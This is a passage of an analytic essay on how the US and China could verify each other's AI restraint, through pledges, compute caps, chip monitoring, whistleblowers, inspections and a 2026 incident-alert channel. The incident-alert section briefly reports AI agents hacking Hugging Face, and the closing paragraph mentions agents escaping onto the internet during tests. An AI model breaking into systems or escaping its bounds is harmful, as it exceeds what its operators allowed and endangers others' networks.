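A state racing in secret would probably promise restraint too, so a pledge is weak evidence. If a concealed racer would make the pledge with probability 0.85 and a restrained state with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and a rival's confidence that the state is restrained rises only from 50% to 51%. A pledge can still matter later, because the state can then be caught breaking it.

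CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, looked for more demanding signals in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and sorted them by the four kinds of cost that Quek also uses. A government could tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models or by voting for rules in an international body. It could sink costs into test facilities or a licensing system for AI algorithms. Long-term inspections and tools for tracking the chips in data centers would have installment costs. Work on technical standards, or on models that are easier to interpret, would have reducible costs.

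Of these signals, chip accounting would give the most direct evidence of whether a government has slowed down. Most of the others would show only that it takes care. A government racing in secret also wants its models to work, so it would build test facilities too, and it could exempt its secret project from a licensing system that binds everyone else.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that signals can be powerful when governments and companies send them together. If Washington announced a slowdown and American companies then cut their chip orders, Beijing would learn more than it could from the announcement alone.

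Many developers publish safety rules that set out which tests a model must pass and what happens if it fails. Any company can write such rules today, and if they are specific, outsiders can notice a breach. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that leading companies had spent less on safety than they promised, rushed releases and published safety frameworks that lacked commitments. A rule that applies only at release also does not cover models that a company trains and keeps for its own use. Outsiders would learn more from a rule that visibly hurt the company that wrote it, for instance by making it abandon a finished model.

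### Assessors inside companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Evaluators with that access can see an unreleased model or a more efficient training method, which satellites can't detect. Companies can admit outside evaluators now, without a treaty or new hardware.

However, an assessor at one company does not examine government laboratories or competitors, so Washington could race in secret while a careful company reported honestly on itself. Beijing would also have to trust the assessors, and it would probably discount a clean report from an American group. It might believe a joint team, but Anthropic would then have to show its methods to Chinese inspectors.

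The terms of access also matter, because if a company can block damaging reports, the published ones will be favorable whether or not it has something to hide.

### Declarations and caps that outsiders can see

A government could declare all its large data centers and the chips inside them. Unless a rival can check the list, it is another pledge rather than evidence. Satellite photographs, customs records and chipmakers' sales figures already allow some checking. A large site missing from the list would be a serious warning sign, though an official could have left it out by mistake.

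China would find it particularly hard to declare all its chips honestly. There are signs that several recent Chinese models used Blackwell chips, which Washington had barred from China, so a full declaration might mean admitting to smuggling. A restrained China could omit those chips for the same reason a racing China would. If Washington promised not to punish past purchases, China would find it much easier to make an honest declaration, and an incomplete one would be more suspicious.

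A visible cap on computing capacity is a stronger signal than a list. A state could immediately stop adding power at its known sites or leave finished data center halls empty, and analysts could confirm this from the cooling equipment. Faking the cap would be expensive, because a state racing in secret would have to pay for the same capacity again at a hidden site.

Under a cap on electrical power alone, a country could still increase its computing by using newer chips, which do more work per watt. The cap would therefore have to cover chips as well, and it would still miss better algorithms. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public records only as supplements to stronger methods.

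### Checking how a state uses its chips

Stronger methods would have to establish what the chips were doing. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of compute are real and comply with the rules. They also have to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, either at known data centers or on chips hidden elsewhere. The proposal covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months.

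Three of the six methods they recommend monitor machines. Security features in chips could log traces of their activity. Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work. Sensors such as power meters could estimate how much computing a site had done.

The sensor method could combine these checks. An operator declares every large job it ran in a month. The sensors estimate the site's total computing, and the declared jobs have to add up to that total, because a gap would mean the chips had done undeclared work. A small separate cluster, secured by both governments, then repeats randomly chosen parts of the jobs and compares the results to check that the jobs are genuine.

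Inspectors can detect falsification in a declared training run by rerunning a small sample of it. If an operator had falsified 5% of the segments, rerunning 50 random segments would have a 92% chance of exposing at least one falsified segment, however long the run was. Verifying a site's total chip use is harder, because a 5% error at a site with 100,000 chips would leave room for 5,000 chips to do undeclared work, enough to count as large-scale use.

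None of the three machine-based methods is reliable enough yet to depend on heavily. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect determined states to get around the hardware until engineers make substantial progress. A proposed solution is also much less reassuring than a device that an intelligence agency has tried and failed to fool.

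Chip security features also have a political problem. Beijing has already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, so it is unlikely to rely on an American-designed monitor inside them. Washington would have similar doubts about Huawei's chips.

Even excellent monitoring of declared sites provides little evidence about hidden ones. The table uses the earlier monitoring figures, in which an honest state passes a check 90% of the time. It is also based on the assumption that some concealed racers would work only at hidden sites and so would pass as often as an honest state.

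| Share of concealed racers using only hidden sites | Ratio if checks catch 90% of violations at declared sites | Ratio if checks catch all of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | A pass rules out racing |
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |

If half of all concealed racers would hide their sites, perfecting the checks at declared sites would raise the ratio only from 1.8 to 2. Repeating the checks every month would not help much either, because a racer with a hidden site would keep passing. Governments that are unsure about hidden sites should therefore put much of their effort into finding them, even if monitoring of known sites remains imperfect.

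Monitoring large-scale computing use detects some models that a company never releases, because training them leaves a record, but it misses algorithmic advances made in small experiments. Baker and colleagues add that verifying compliance with a technical rule, such as a limit on the number of operations in a training run, doesn't establish that the rule addresses the danger. A state could honor the limit and still find a way to get far more from each operation.

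*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, argues that the political prospects of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify compliance. If so, engineers' progress on verification tools partly determines which agreements diplomats can propose.

### People who might talk

The other three methods depend on people: protected whistleblowers, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple and think whistleblower programs could start soon. Insiders could reveal hidden sites, unreleased models and new algorithms, and no other source could reveal all three.

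The chance that an insider exposes a hidden project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each member has a 0.2% chance of reporting the project in a given year. A project with 1,000 people would have an 86% chance of exposure within a year, while one with 100 people would have an 18% chance.

The Soviet biological weapons program is a reason to distrust calculations that assume each person in a secret program decides independently whether to speak. The program employed tens of thousands of people, yet the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik did not defect until 1989, 17 years after Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which the program violated. People who fear the same police do not make that decision independently.

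If no one reports a secret American AI project, Beijing should be somewhat reassured that none exists, but Washington can infer less from a lack of reports from China. American engineers who object to a secret project can go to a newspaper or to Congress, at some risk to their careers and perhaps their freedom. Chinese engineers who told a foreign inspector about a state project could expect much worse. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, but China would have to permit these protections.

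Interviews can reveal contradictions between employees' accounts if the employees cannot coordinate their lies. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could also abuse them. Intelligence agencies already gather evidence and need no permission to do so, but they often cannot share it, so a third country has little way of checking an accusation.

Combining the six methods would help if they failed for different reasons. If each independently caught half of all violations, together they would miss fewer than 2%. But a hidden site full of unregistered chips could evade the three methods that monitor machines, and the three that depend on people would then miss about 12% of such sites. False alarms would also add up across methods, so the governments would have to agree on how much evidence justifies an accusation.

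### Why a restrained state might refuse inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states often fail to reach arms agreements that would benefit them. Inspectors have to see enough to be confident that the other side is complying, but what they see may also help their government win a war. No agreement is possible if proving compliance takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

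Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in the interwar arms competition among the great powers, the Cold War and Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had reason to fear inspections. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's security forces. The trade-off doesn't always prevent a deal. Moscow admitted American inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty, when both sides wanted an agreement and the weapons were easy to count.

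With AI, inspection could expose both secrets and targets. A trained model is a file, and an inspector who copied it could wipe out years of advantage. A complete list of data centers and their power supplies would help anyone planning sabotage. The United States has more secrets to lose, but China may have more to fear from such a list, because outsiders know less about its sites than about American ones, many of which they can already locate from planning records.

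Engineers have tried to design checks that provide proof without exposing sensitive information. In the check that reruns parts of a training job, the operator's data would stay inside the jointly secured cluster, and inspectors would receive only the result of the comparison. Network taps could also analyze traffic confidentially.

These methods protect secrets better than locations, because inspectors have to visit a site to install a meter. For nuclear weapons, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed in 2019 that a state hand over its full declaration in encrypted form and unlock it piece by piece. The state could not change the declaration afterward, and inspectors would learn only a few locations at a time. The same idea seems suited to data centers, though satellites would find many of them anyway.

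Baker and colleagues warn against monitoring devices that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A monitor that could also switch off a rival's chips would be a weapon, so even a state that was holding back on AI would have good reason to refuse it.

Protecting secrets during inspections also makes both acceptance and refusal more informative. Suppose 40% of restrained states and 10% of concealed racers would accept intrusive inspection. A restrained state is then four times as likely to accept as a racer, but a refusal lowers a rival's confidence that the state is restrained only from 50% to 40%, because most restrained states refuse too. If technology that better protected secrets led 80% of restrained states to accept and left the racers at 10%, a restrained state would be eight times as likely to accept, and a refusal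 would lower confidence from 50% to 18%. Racers would also find it harder to justify refusing on security grounds.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Outsiders can learn little from restraint they cannot check, as a recent decision by the American company Anthropic shows. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue.

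The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay's length. A gap this large is plausible when a company continues its other research and its competitors do not stop.

Anthropic said the delay was meant to make its next model safer, and six weeks of security work could achieve this even if AI progress barely slowed. But a Chinese official who wants to know how much American AI has slowed should use the estimate of two or three days, not the six weeks.

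Beijing would have trouble confirming even the six weeks. Anthropic's chips can work on other things in the meantime, so the cooling equipment would look the same from above. Someone with access like an employee's could check whether pretraining had started, but Beijing would have to believe that person. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A foreign observer cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding a model for safety or keeping its best model for itself or its government.

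The delay is stronger evidence about Amodei than about the United States. Chinese commentators had called safety a pretext in September. In the earlier example, the probability of a pretext was 28% after accounting for Amodei's requests for both chip controls and outside evaluators. If a sincere executive would postpone pretraining with probability 0.3 and an insincere one with probability 0.1, the delay lowers that figure to about 12%. Anthropic's plan to sell shares weakens the inference, because a reputation for caution might appeal to some investors.

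Washington's intentions have much less effect on whether one private company pauses. If such a pause were 12% likely under a restrained American government and 10% likely under a racing one, seeing it would raise Beijing's confidence in American restraint only from 50% to about 55%. Trump had called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy, so Anthropic was very unlikely to be acting on his behalf.

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* describes Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a competitor had released a similar product as a costly signal of restraint. The signal was mainly to other American companies, which could see the business Anthropic was giving up. A foreign government also needs to know what every other American developer is doing. Beijing would learn much more if all the leading American companies paused, their government supported them, and inspectors Beijing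 trusted confirmed the dates.

### Official talks under two names

Unlike Anthropic, governments can speak for their countries. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments announced it. The promise limited only how AI is used, so each country could keep it while building AI as fast as possible. Each also gave up little by making it, since no leader is eager to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. And outsiders can't see whether a human would really make the decision.

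Talks on AI more generally took longer to arrange. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalize it. The first session took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as placing it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. That gave the talks an existing forum, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

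Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they described the talks differently. A White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both leaders had agreed to use this term instead of artificial intelligence. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" (*Urgent*, 2026). Two days later, a foreign ministry spokesman was still calling it an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

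The American name could cause a misunderstanding. Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, but researchers use the term for a system far beyond human ability. A Chinese analyst might take the name as an admission that Washington is racing to build such a system. An official on either side might wonder whether an "SI incident" includes an accident with an ordinary model.

The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. The Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Within a week of the Washington summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

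On November 10, Treasury Secretary Bessent set out a more cooperative agenda, in which he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could make both countries' models safer, but it would reveal little about how fast either country is developing them, because a government can test models carefully and still build them in secret.

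### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, for an hour during a regional summit in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

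The Chinese summary is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and says AI should always remain under human control. The summary reports no agreement about military AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology, September | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Continued to say "artificial intelligence" |
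| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control of military AI, November | Both leaders agreed to it | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since official summaries leave things out. But in September, too, Washington reported more agreement than Beijing did, that time over the name. Until China confirms a military agreement, American officials should be slow to treat Chinese conduct that departs from Bessent's version as a broken promise. Otherwise, the announcement could make China appear to break an agreement it never made.

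Nine days after Trump and Xi met, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Even a detailed agreement would be hard to check, and a state racing in secret could sign it as readily as one showing restraint. It would at least give both armies a common standard to cite when deciding what AI may do without human approval.

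Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. CSET warns that simultaneous signals can contradict one another. A Chinese official who believes the United States wants to contain China could discount the friendly meeting, while one who wants cooperation could treat the chip rules as routine enforcement.

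### What an incident alert can correct

The September channel has a narrower purpose than the dialogue, and neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned progress on it in their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting. The channel would be most useful when one government mistakes an accident for an attack. In July 2026, 700 agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Beijing could easily make that mistake if similar agents got into a Chinese military network.

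A group of American and Chinese security experts considered a case in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network. They warned that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that the group proposed keeping AI away from nuclear systems, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks and setting up a hotline.

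A government that receives an alert still has to decide whether to believe it, because an attacker might also call its attack an accident. Suppose Beijing gives the two explanations even odds and expects an alert after 80% of accidents and 40% of attacks. An alert then raises its estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 67%. If the alert also includes working instructions for stopping the agents, which Beijing expects Washington to provide after 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, the estimate rises to 92%. Most of the reassurance comes from the instructions, since an attacker would not want to defeat its own attack.

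A channel can also make silence more dangerous. With the same figures, the absence of an alert would lower the estimated probability of an accident from 50% to 25%, whereas without a channel it would not change the estimate. Yet Washington might send no alert simply because the company responsible had missed the problem or failed to report it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, doubts that the two sides will use the mechanism effectively, and Lim and Kok note that it gives companies no role. Silence would be less misleading if companies had to notify their own government immediately.

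In September, it was still unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

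Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides don't need strategic trust to set up such a channel and only have to admit that they share vulnerabilities. This is more encouraging than Xiao Qian's suggestion that Chinese diplomats prefer trust before cooperation. Sun recommends named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. The contacts would also need to answer when called. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

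An alert can correct a belief about one event, but it cannot show how much compute a country has hidden or what its leaders want. A government's interest in a hotline is also poor evidence of restraint, because a government that is racing recklessly has more accidents to explain and so more reason to want one.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, are a possible model. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that people often cite them as a precedent. The centers operate around the clock and have carried routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, as well as urgent messages.

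An AI channel between the US and China could carry notices of large tests in which agents might escape onto the internet. Staff on both sides would get regular practice using it, and each government could compare the notices with what it later observed.
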